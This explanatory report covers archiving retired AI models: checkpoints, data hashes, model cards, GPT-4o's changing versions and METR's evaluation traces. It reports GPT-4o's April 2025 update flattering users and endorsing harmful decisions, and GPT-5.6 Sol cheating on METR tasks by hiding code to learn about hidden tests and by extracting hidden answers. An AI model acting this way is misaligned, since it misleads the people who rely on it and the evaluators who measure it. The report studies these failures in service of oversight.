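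Researchers can still use retrained models to answer general questions. If several of them develop the same ability at about the same point in training, the recipe is probably responsible. Retraining is also becoming practical for small models. Ai2 needs about a day on eight accelerators to pre-train the smallest Olmicro model, and about a week on 128 to train the largest. But if a court wants to know why a retired model gave a particular answer, a retrained model might answer differently, and nobody could tell whether the original would have done so too.

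### The cost of keeping checkpoints

Full checkpoints take up much more space than the weights alone. A common arrangement uses about 14 bytes per parameter, with 2 for the working copy of the weight, 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for two running averages in the optimizer state. A checkpoint of a model with one trillion parameters then takes up 14 TB, and a hundred of them take up 1,400 TB. At the $20 per terabyte per month assumed earlier, storing one copy of all hundred costs $336,000 a year. Storing only the 2-byte weights from the same checkpoints takes 200 TB and costs $48,000 a year.

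IFM publishes a great deal, but it did not keep every checkpoint. It saved one about every 250 steps to recover from failures. The flagship's pre-training took 450,000 steps, which makes about 1,800 checkpoints. At 14 bytes per parameter, each would be about 5.3 TB, for a total of more than 9 PB. IFM deleted older checkpoints during training and usually kept one every 5,000 steps.

An archive can save most of the cost by keeping full checkpoints only where someone might want to resume training, such as at the end of each stage and whenever the developers changed the data or settings. For example, IFM changed the flagship's data mixture after 210,000 steps and discarded the optimizer state at the same time. A researcher would need the checkpoint from just before that change to study the new mixture's effect.

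The archive should also keep every model that went into a merged model. IFM started mid-training, the flagship's second main stage, from the average of four checkpoints saved 1,500 steps apart. Later it trained five specialised versions, for tasks such as search and tool use, and merged them into one. An inspector would need those five versions to find out which one a behaviour came from, because the merged weights do not show it.

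For the rest of the run, weights alone are enough for most studies. Pythia's spacing is a good one to copy because doubling the interval at the start captures the fastest changes with only a few files. For the trillion-parameter model, ten full checkpoints would take up 140 TB and ninety with weights alone would take up 180 TB. The total of 320 TB is less than a quarter of the space needed for a hundred full checkpoints, and storing it would cost $76,800 a year.

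A few checkpoints from failed attempts are also worth keeping. In the first phase of the flagship's training, 69% of the loss spikes occurred on branches that IFM later abandoned. A loss curve that showed only the successful path would make the run look much more stable than it was. Logs are small, so the archive can keep all of them.

Each checkpoint needs a label with both its training stage and its step, because developers often restart the step count at a new stage. It also needs the right tokenizer. Researchers loaded 43 checkpoints of OLMoE, another Ai2 model, for *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) and had to correct a vocabulary mismatch in those from a later training stage. They could do so because Ai2 had published a suitable tokenizer with another version of the model.

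### When the archive cannot keep the data

Copyright, privacy and licences are usually bigger obstacles to keeping training data than its size. IFM's 21.6 TB would fit in the space of two full checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model. Some court settlements require a company to destroy a dataset. In 2023 the main host of Books3, a collection of pirated books in the Pile, removed it after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group. A researcher who wanted to repeat the Pythia experiments from the original text would now have to find another copy.

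If an archive cannot keep the training text, it can keep a list of sources, with each document's hash and collection date. An inspector who has a copy of a document can compute its hash and check whether the document was in the training data. Someone who finds what looks like a lost part of the dataset can use the list to check that it is the right version. The archive can also record the order of the data in little space. Pythia's training used about 146 million sequences, so a list with an 8-byte number for each would take 1.2 GB, and a 32-byte hash for each would add 4.7 GB.

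A different edition of a book, or a web page with a new date, will not match the list of hashes, so the archive should keep the code that cleaned the text and record hashes from before and after cleaning. It should also be careful about publishing hashes of short pieces of personal information, such as phone numbers, because anyone can hash every possible phone number and look for matches in the list.

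Hashes cannot help an inspector who does not know what to look for. Researchers cannot search them for insults, medical records or passages that resemble a model's answer, or train a model on them. A list of web addresses is more useful at first, but becomes less useful as pages change or disappear. If the law allows an archive to hold the text but not to publish it, supervised access would be much better than either list, because researchers could search the text.

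Synthetic data, which models or other programs generate for training, needs different treatment because an archivist cannot collect it again from an outside source. K2 Horizon's pre-training data includes about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. If IFM and everyone who downloaded this text lost their copies, a list of hashes could not be used to recover it.

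## Model cards and the changes made to GPT-4o under one name

Most developers publish much less about their models than Ai2 or IFM. For many models, the only detailed official description is a model card or system card, which usually appears once, at release. The model may change later without getting a new name. From May 2024, OpenAI used the name GPT-4o for a series of models that behaved differently from one another, and it published one full system card for them.

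### The nine parts of a model card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that anyone who releases a trained model should publish with it a one- or two-page record called a model card. The card they presented at a conference in January 2019 has nine parts.

| Part | What it records |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, training method, licence, contact address |
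| Intended use | The tasks and users the developer had in mind, and uses outside the model's scope |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance |
| Metrics | The measures of performance, any cutoffs, and how the developer estimated uncertainty |
| Evaluation data | The test datasets, the reasons for choosing them and how the developer prepared them |
| Training data | The same details if possible, otherwise at least an outline |
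| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group separately and for combinations of groups |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, foreseeable harms and steps taken to reduce them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Anything else, such as groups missing from the tests |

Mitchell and colleagues wanted separate results for each group because an average can hide a serious fault. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student, found that commercial face-recognition systems did not detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that these systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women.

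The "version" entry should describe how a model differs from earlier versions, so that readers can connect a known bug with the version that has it. One of the paper's two sample cards compares test results for versions 1 and 5 of TOXICITY, a program that estimates how likely people are to find a comment toxic. Version 1 did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5's results were more equal across groups. A card with only version 5's results would mislead anyone studying comments that version 1 had scored.

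System cards also cover safeguards outside the model and are often dozens of pages long. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, for example, describes a separate program that checks whether the model is speaking in an approved voice. Companies use the terms "model card" and "system card" inconsistently, so an archivist should check what a document covers instead of relying on its title.

### Why limitations are hard to list before release

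Known faults may appear on a model card under intended use, in the results for particular groups or among the caveats, since none of the card's nine parts is called "limitations". A later inspector needs the list of faults more than anything else on the card, because someone who has the weights can work out the model's size and rerun a standard test but may never look for a fault that nobody mentioned. A court may also need to know when the company learned of a fault, which the weights cannot show.

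Developers cannot complete this part before release because some faults are too rare to appear in testing. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation in 100,000. The probability that 10,000 test conversations contain no such answer is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90%. If the public has 100 million conversations a day with the chatbot, about 1,000 will contain a dangerous answer.

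Testers also tend to hold short conversations about problems they already have in mind, while users may confide in a chatbot for months. Developers also have a reason to play down the problems they find. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and doubt that a standard format could prevent misleading results in the near future.

### One name, many versions

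| Date | What happened to GPT-4o | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | Launch, with the first dated snapshot in the API | Launch post with test scores and a short safety summary |
| August 2024 | Second snapshot, dated 6 August | System card on 8 August |
| November 2024 | Third snapshot, dated 20 November | Short notice |
| March 2025 | Image generation and other changes in ChatGPT | Addendum to the system card on image generation; release notes |
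| 25 April 2025 | Update that made it flatter users, withdrawn from 28 April | Release note; two explanations once the withdrawal had begun |
| August 2025 | Removal from ChatGPT, then return for paying users | Release notes for GPT-5 |
| 13 February 2026 | Retirement from ChatGPT | Announcement on 29 January |
| 23 October 2026 | Shutdown date of the first snapshot | Notice in April |

For the first 87 days after GPT-4o's launch, users had only the launch post. OpenAI then published a much more detailed system card. More than 100 outside testers had examined the model in four phases, starting with early checkpoints, so some of their findings concerned versions that OpenAI never released. OpenAI rated the model's risk as low for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy, and medium for persuasion. It also warned that people might become emotionally attached to the model, after noticing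 testers who spoke to it as if they shared a bond, and said this needed more study.

The card came out two days after the date in the second snapshot's name, and its title does not specify which snapshot it covers. The short name "gpt-4o" does not identify a single snapshot either. A developer's list in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, shows that by mid-2026 the name pointed to the August 2024 snapshot, which did not exist when OpenAI introduced the name. A program that requested "gpt-4o" throughout that period must therefore have switched models at some point, even if nobody edited it.

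The version in ChatGPT changed more often. OpenAI later counted five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in roughly its first year. Developers could use a related model under the name "chatgpt-4o-latest", which VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes as a text-only chat model, distinct from the full GPT-4o. In *Feedback on Deprecation of ChatGPT-4o Feb 17, 2026 API Endpoint*, another forum thread, a user argues that people had been talking to this model in ChatGPT. If so, none of the three dated snapshots can show exactly how ChatGPT behaved.

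OpenAI still changes models without changing their names. According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI introduced the name "chat-latest" in May 2026 and changed the model behind it in June, August and October. The entries date each change but do not identify the snapshot. In September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI also fixed a fault in how they processed images and kept their names. It advised developers who used images to rerun their tests, and a historian would have reason to do the same.

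### The update that flattered users

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on 25 April 2025. In the release note, it promised better problem-solving and subtle changes to GPT-4o's responses. Users soon found that the model praised almost anything they wrote and endorsed even plainly dangerous decisions, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 about the campaign to save GPT-4o. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

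*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published on 2 May 2025, explains what had gone wrong. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In this kind of training, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that this score and other changes had together weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check.

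The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it before the full release seemed to like it, but some expert testers had felt that the model's manner was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' doubts. It later called this the wrong decision. The trial with users was unlikely to reveal the problem, because a flattering model will do well in any test of whether people like it.

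No public document accurately described the April 2025 version of GPT-4o when OpenAI released it. The system card was more than eight months old, and the release note described the changes OpenAI had intended to make. Outsiders cannot test that version now, because none of the dated GPT-4o snapshots is from that month.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to stop a release, and to list known limitations even for small updates. Its *Model Release Notes* now describe changes in style. The entry for a May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant, for instance, mentions fewer overly long answers and bullet points. To measure such a change, an inspector would also need reference outputs from before and after it.

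### When GPT-4o was retired

*The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) describes how OpenAI removed GPT-4o and other older models from its consumer apps when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

In late September 2025, users who had selected GPT-4o noticed that another model was answering some of their emotional or sensitive messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained publicly that this was a safety measure, as 量子位 reports. A saved conversation from this period may contain answers from two models, and only OpenAI's logs could show which model wrote which answer.

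OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, with no change to the API for the time being. OpenAI had scheduled "chatgpt-4o-latest" to shut down on 17 February, and business customers could still use GPT-4o in their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

The first GPT-4o snapshot almost certainly closed on 23 October 2026, as planned. The *Changelog* has no entry for the shutdown, so a historian has to infer it from other evidence. Four days after that date, Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* that OpenAI had switched off old versions of GPT-4 and o1 on 23 October. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) confirms that o3-mini and o4-mini closed the same day. All of these models were on the same list as the GPT-4o snapshot. By November,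 the snapshot had also disappeared from OpenAI's table of upcoming shutdowns.

The other two snapshots are due to close on 14 January 2027. OpenAI gave notice on 14 October 2026, three months ahead instead of the six months its policy normally requires.

### What an archived card needs

An archived card should identify exactly what it describes. For an open-weight model, it can give a hash of the weights file. The maker of a hosted model could also publish a hash, because nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. If that isn't possible, the card should at least name the dated snapshot rather than use a name the company can reassign. It should also list the versions of the system prompt and filters, since OpenAI's first response to the flattery was to change the prompt.

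The card needs a change history that covers each product separately. A single entry such as "GPT-4o, May 2024 to February 2026" would be wrong for the API and would leave out at least five major updates in ChatGPT. An entry for the April 2025 update might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Hashes of the weights, system prompt and filters (only OpenAI could supply these) |
| In service | ChatGPT; release complete on 25 April 2025, withdrawal from 28 April |
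| Change | New training score based on users' ratings, among other changes |
| Tests before release | Favourable automated tests and user trial; doubts among expert testers; no release test for sycophancy |
| Limitation found later | Flattered users and endorsed harmful decisions; users reported it within days |
| Response | New system prompt on 27 April, then return to an earlier version, identified by its hash |
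| Documents | Original release note, unchanged, with links to both later explanations |

For each limitation, the card should record when somebody found it, when the company learned of it and which versions it affects. Companies need a place to record faults they learn of after release, even if the model is about to be retired. Anthropic could use its post-deployment reports for this if it published them.

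A correction to a system card should appear in the card as a dated note that leaves the old text readable, and the archive should keep every earlier edition with its own hash. If OpenAI added a discussion of sycophancy to the August 2024 system card today without marking the addition, readers would think it had known about the problem in 2024, but if it published the correction only elsewhere, many readers would never see it.

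Official notices can contain mistakes that matter later. The email quoted in *Deprecation notice* gave October 2026 as the shutdown date for a GPT-4 snapshot that had already closed in March. It also listed "gpt-4-turbo" but not the dated snapshot that name pointed to, so developers had to ask whether the snapshot was closing too. If an archivist corrected the list without keeping the original, later readers could not tell why the developers were confused.

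### How complete published cards are

Few developers fill in the parts that an inspector most needs. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed 32,111 model cards from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. About 74% had something about training, but only about 17% had a section on limitations and about 15% had one on evaluation. An earlier study, *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), also found a large gap between what Mitchell and colleagues proposed and what developers published.

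The Hugging Face cards predate the current generation of models, and many describe small projects by individuals. Large companies do not necessarily disclose more, even though they have more staff to write documentation. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score was 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024, but the researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies, so the two averages are not directly comparable. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people used their models after release.

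Both studies measure whether information is present, which is easier to check than whether it is true or up to date. A company could get full marks for a system card and then replace the model it describes. A better test for an archive would be to pick a date and a product at random and check whether any published document identifies the model in use that day and its known faults. No published document did so for GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 26 April 2025.

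### The proposal to release GPT-4o's weights

On 7 October 2026 a GPT-4o user called BlueBeba proposed an "archival open-weight release" of the model. Under the proposal, as 量子位 summarises it, OpenAI would adopt an archiving policy for retired models and publish GPT-4o's weights under a suitable licence. It would not have to release the training data, internal tools or training methods.

Earlier campaigns asked for different things.

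| Date in 2026 | Who asked | Request |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | *Save GPT-4o*, a petition | Weights and architecture, under a non-commercial research licence |
| 10 February | The #keep4o community | Restored access in ChatGPT and text-only weights |
| July | A coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group | Weights of the March 2025 version, under a licence that also allows commercial use |
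| 7 October | BlueBeba | Weights, and an archiving policy for all retired models |

Many supporters want to keep using a model they relied on. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed nearly 1,500 posts from the week in August 2025 when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. More than 33% of the posts described the model as more than a tool, and 22% described it as a companion, according to The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o*. Another petition, *Open Source GPT-4o*, argues that neurodivergent people depend on it. Some users find the remaining API snapshots less communicative than "chatgpt-4o-latest".

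Research is another reason to release GPT-4o, and it doesn't depend on anyone's attachment to the model. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for most users, and people will want to study its effects on those users. Several families have sued OpenAI since August 2025, and seven lawsuits that November alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions in long conversations. Independent researchers could investigate such claims much better with the model than with saved conversations. They would need the versions those users had used, including the one from April 2025, which none of these campaigns specifically requests.

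The lawsuits are also a reason not to release the weights to everyone. A Greek summary of TechCrunch's reporting on Liberal.gr describes GPT-4o as the OpenAI model with the highest score for sycophancy. VentureBeat reports the objection that OpenAI's training made the model prone to flattery, and that its users' devotion is evidence of this. That tendency may explain some of the campaign's support, but it does not weaken the case for research. However, a public copy could harm some of the people who most want it, and OpenAI could no longer send their sensitive messages to another model.

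The Austrian-led coalition answers the safety objection by citing the low ratings for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy in the August 2024 system card. But the coalition wants the March 2025 version, and those ratings don't establish how that version would have scored. The ratings for dangerous knowledge probably still hold, since later updates mostly changed the model's manner. Persuasion, which OpenAI rated medium, is more relevant here.

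OpenAI also has commercial reasons to refuse, because rivals could learn from the weights and, if the licence allowed it, build a competing product on them. An old model can be unprofitable to run and still contain trade secrets, though BlueBeba sees a contradiction in calling the model outdated while treating it as too valuable to release. OpenAI accepts open weights in principle. It has released models such as gpt-oss:120b, and TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reports that it signed an open letter in favour of open-weight AI in July 2026, but neither action obliges it to release GPT-4o.

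OpenAI reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, puts this at about 100,000 people. ARY News' *OpenAI officially retires GPT-4o and legacy models* (2026) puts it at 800,000, apparently by applying that percentage to weekly users. *Save GPT-4o*, a petition for the model's weights, objects that free users could not choose GPT-4o and that ChatGPT kept switching others away from it. By 11 October, *Save GPT-4o* had only 472 signatures, while the petition to keep the model available had 23,930. Far more people seem to want the service back than want the weights, which most of them could not run.

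If OpenAI will not release the weights, the coalition asks it to at least promise publicly not to delete them. None of the objections to open release applies to such a promise, and storage is cheap. OpenAI could also let approved researchers question the stored versions under supervision. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, the forum post about what happens to retired weights, the developer also asks whether OpenAI documents how GPT-4o behaved, including its known edge cases. 量子位 reported that, as of 11 October, OpenAI had not responded to the campaigners' requests.

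## Re-scoring GPT-5.6 Sol from its evaluation traces

A model card usually gives a test result as a single number. In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, calculated three very different numbers from one set of test runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated cheating. It could do this because it had a record of what happened in each run, whereas someone with only one of the numbers could not work out the other two.

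### The 50% time horizon

METR gives a model a set of software tasks, lets it try each one several times and marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. It also estimates how long a skilled person would need for each task. Models generally pass less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to this decline:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of passing a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model can work by itself. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

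### Three results for Sol

METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

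| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The longest task in its suite takes a person less than 30 hours, so the two higher estimates are far longer than any task Sol attempted. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

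None of the rules is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding such runs left METR with no data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model.

The choice affects how Sol compares with other models. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR instead used the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models.

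### How METR finds cheating and what it publishes

METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. This requires full traces, because in a list of scores, a pass obtained by reading the hidden tests looks the same as an honest one. The unflagged traces are worth keeping too, since a better detector may later find cheating that METR missed.

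METR published its estimates for Sol and a few examples of cheating, but it does not appear to have published the traces. It does publish its analysis code and the data behind its earlier time horizons. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the set of 228 tasks used for Sol, links to data for both that set and the previous one. The list of updates on METR's measurements page ends on 8 May 2026, so it does not include Sol.

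### A small example

Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at a task and passes 12 of them, and reviewers flag 4 of the 12 passes as cheating.

| Rule | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating counts as success | 12 / 20 | 60% |
| Cheating counts as failure | (12 − 4) / 20 | 40% |
| Discard cheating runs | (12 − 4) / (20 − 4) | 50% |

If an archive keeps only the 60%, nobody can recover the other two rates. A model that scored 60% without cheating would keep that rate under every rule, but one that cheated in all 12 of its passes would drop to 0% under either of the stricter rules.

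Adding the number of flagged runs to the archive would help only as long as everyone accepted the reviewers' decisions, because nobody could correct them without the traces. Suppose someone rereads the traces ten years later, clears one of the four flagged runs, and finds that the model also tried to cheat in two of its failed attempts. The success rate would then be 9/20 (45%) if cheating counts as failure, or 9/15 (60%) if all five cheating runs are discarded.

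### What a usable trace contains

| Field | Why a later inspector needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact prompt | METR believes that the wording of the task and of the harness's instructions can affect how often a model cheats |
| Model version | METR had access to both the final version of Sol and a "railfree" one |
| Sampling settings and limits | A run may fail because the model used up its allowance of text |
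| Harness version | GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes with METR's old harness and 6.0 with its new one |
| Task version | METR changed 53 tasks and removed 15 for its current set, in some cases because they were easy to cheat on or had scoring errors |
| Tool outputs | They reveal what the model saw, such as the contents of a hidden file |
| Visible reasoning | It may reveal that the model knew the answer beforehand or meant to break a rule |
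| Grader's decision | The individual test results help to separate a wrong answer from a faulty test |
| Human annotations | They record who flagged a run or changed its score, and why |

A trace should also show whether its reasoning is the model's full text or a summary. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's raw reasoning, which ordinary users of a hosted model may not get. The trace has to record what the model did, because the model can act differently in a rerun, even with the same settings.

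### Inspect logs

Inspect is an open-source harness from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In January 2026, METR moved its tests to Inspect from Vivaria, its own system, so it now uses a widely adopted log format.

According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect writes a log for every task it evaluates. The top level records the task, model, settings and overall results. The next level has an entry for each sample (one attempt at one test item) with the input, output, target answer and score. UK AISI's *Log Dataframes* describes two finer levels, which list each message in a sample and each event with its timing.

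These logs can take up several gigabytes, partly because an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, usually sends the whole conversation so far with every request. If each step adds one message and the log stores every request in full, a log of N steps holds 1 + 2 + … + N = N(N + 1)/2 messages. A log of 200 steps would hold 20,100 messages, only 200 of them distinct. Since version 0.3.206, Inspect has avoided this duplication and used better compression, and UK AISI reports that logs of typical agent tests have become about ten times smaller.

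By default, Inspect saves the raw requests to a model's service and the raw replies only for the first few calls and for errors, which is not quite enough for an archive. An archivist who wants proof of exactly what the service received has to turn on full recording before the run starts.

Inspect's default log format, .eval, is a compact binary format that UK AISI advises programmers to read through Inspect's own functions. Those functions may not work in 2050, so an archive can keep a copy of each log in JSON, a plain-text format that many programs can read, beside the original. UK AISI's *inspect log* describes a command that prints any log as JSON. Some other tools can also read .eval files, including Docent, an analysis program covered in Transluce's *Inspect*.

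Inspect also has functions for the kind of re-scoring METR did. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* explains that a reviewer can change a score and the log will keep the old one in a history. Inspect then recalculates the overall results. A reviewer can also mark a sample as invalid, with a name, time and reason. Inspect will repeat that sample the next time someone runs that set of tests, but this doesn't help once the model has been retired.

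If a test uses its own method of combining scores, Inspect has to load that method from the test's code to recalculate the results, so the archive must keep the code as well as the log. It must also keep an untouched copy of each log, because a programmer can edit a log directly and overwrite the original without using the functions that record changes.

### A shared format for results

Inspect logs cover only tests run in Inspect. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for results from any harness, leaderboard or paper. Each record includes who produced the result, which model they tested, how they accessed it, the settings and the scores. An optional second file holds the individual prompts and answers, including an agent's tool calls. Programs can convert logs from Inspect and two other harnesses to this format.

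By 4 May 2026 the project had collected more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models, originally in 31 formats. On average across the formats, only 23% of results include the temperature and 27% name the service or platform that ran the model. When every result counts equally, the platform is missing or marked as unknown for 98% of them. Batzner and colleagues accepted incomplete records because a strict standard would have excluded most existing results. This makes the missing details easy to see, but nobody can fill in most of them now.

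The collection keeps conflicting scores for the same model and test. For example, it includes scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for Meta's LLaMA 65B on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, which differ because people used different harnesses. Contributors cannot alter an accepted record. EvalEval, the group behind the collection, issues corrections as new versions so that researchers can repeat an analysis on a dated snapshot.

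Individual answers can also explain a strange score. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 tests and compared the answers with those in the official records. Pythia's official score on one reasoning test was zero, but its recorded answers were empty. The rerun produced real answers and a low but nonzero score. A historian who had only the official score would have concluded that Pythia could not solve any of the problems, when something had probably gone wrong in the service that ran it.

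### METR's correction of March 2026

Some corrections need much less than a full trace. On 3 March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in its curve fitting, and the fix lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fitting program had penalised steep curves. This made every curve slightly too shallow.

For strong models, this raised the 50% time horizon. Suppose a model passes 80% of one-hour tasks, so the formula above gives h = 4^(1/β) hours. The horizon is 4 hours if β is 1, but about 4.7 hours if the penalty lowers β to 0.9 and the curve still passes through the same point. A strong model passes most of the tasks in the suite, so METR has few results near or beyond the model's horizon to constrain the curve.

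To make the correction, METR needed each model's success rate on each task, the human time for each task, and a list of which tasks were related (its method gives less weight to each task in a large family). It did not need the models or their transcripts, so it could have corrected a retired model's result just as easily. It could not have made the correction if it had kept only the final horizons.

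METR used the same table of results to test other choices. When it dropped the tasks whose text was public, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%. METR found that a handful of optimisation tasks, a type at which Opus 4.6 was generally strong, accounted for almost all of the difference. Training on the public tasks could also produce such a drop, but Anthropic told METR that the model had not been trained on them.

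Old traces can't replace running a model on a new set of tasks. When METR introduced its current set in January 2026, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out some because they were far behind the leading models or needed a different harness, and others because they were no longer available to the public. METR had run o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4 on the new tasks before those models were withdrawn.

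### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from open-source projects. The model gets a description of a fault and has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 after engineers removed problems they considered unfair, and developers then used it widely to compare models.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems from the benchmark that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers independently examined each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

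Most of the flawed problems had tests that required details the description did not mention. The tests for one problem depended on a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for work beyond the description, such as one set taken from a code change that fixed three faults when the description covered only one.

The 59.4% applies to problems that a strong model often failed, so the proportion of flawed problems in the whole set may be much lower. The 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the 500, but OpenAI did not audit 362 of the 500 in this way.

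OpenAI needed the result of every run to choose the problems, and the engineers needed the descriptions and tests to judge them. The models' solutions and error messages would show whether a correct program had failed. Researchers could also use archived results for each problem to correct old scores. Suppose a model solved 400 of the 500 problems, for a score of 80%. Its score on the 418 problems left after removing the 82 flawed ones is 93% if 10 of its solved problems were flawed, and 84% if 50 were.

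OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems or solutions in training, which removing flawed problems would not fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model referred to the software version that introduced a required setting, although the problem did not mention the setting. A trace without the reasoning would have contained only a correct answer.

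To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce some of the solutions or problem descriptions word for word. This part of the audit needed working models.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It has since found serious flaws in about 30% of that set's 731 public problems too, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*. Archivists should expect later researchers to want to re-score almost any test.

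Traces are useful outside benchmarks as well. METR's August 2026 investigation of an incident involving OpenAI's agents relied on preserved messages from those agents.

### Who should be able to read the traces

The best reason to publish traces is that outsiders find problems the testers missed or did not emphasise. *How to game the METR plot* used METR's published task data to show that the original set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models of 2025 scored. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted different statistical models to the public data. A statistician who works with METR replied that he had built a similar model and agreed with part of the method. The discussion also showed that the public data leave out some information a fuller analysis would use.

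Outside checks are especially important for Sol because METR tested it under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but it acknowledges that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. It advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

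The main reason to restrict traces is that a full trace includes the task and often a correct solution. A company that trains on it, even by accident, will get better scores without building a better model. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private for this reason. *How to game the METR plot* argues that even a public list of topics makes the measurement easier to game. This is a real drawback of publishing task data, but without that data nobody outside METR could have counted the 14 tasks.

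Some traces are dangerous because a successful run on a difficult cybersecurity task may amount to instructions for an attack. Traces can also contain personal data, such as names and email addresses on a web page the agent visited, or passwords left in a test environment. Removing these from thousands of long transcripts is slow, and automatic filters will miss some.

Most of these objections do not apply to a table with one row per run. Sol's table could list a code for the task, how long the task takes a human, the result and whether reviewers flagged the run for cheating. Anyone could then recalculate all three time horizons and try other scoring rules. They would still have to trust the reviewers' flags, so METR could let a few outside experts read a random sample of flagged and unflagged traces on its computers and publish how often they disagreed with the reviewers.

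A published analysis is less useful to an archive if it doesn't name the models. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 runs by nine models on private cybersecurity tasks but identifies the models' developers only as A and B. Readers can learn how such agents tend to behave, but not which results belong to a particular retired model. The testers should at least keep the real names with the stored traces.

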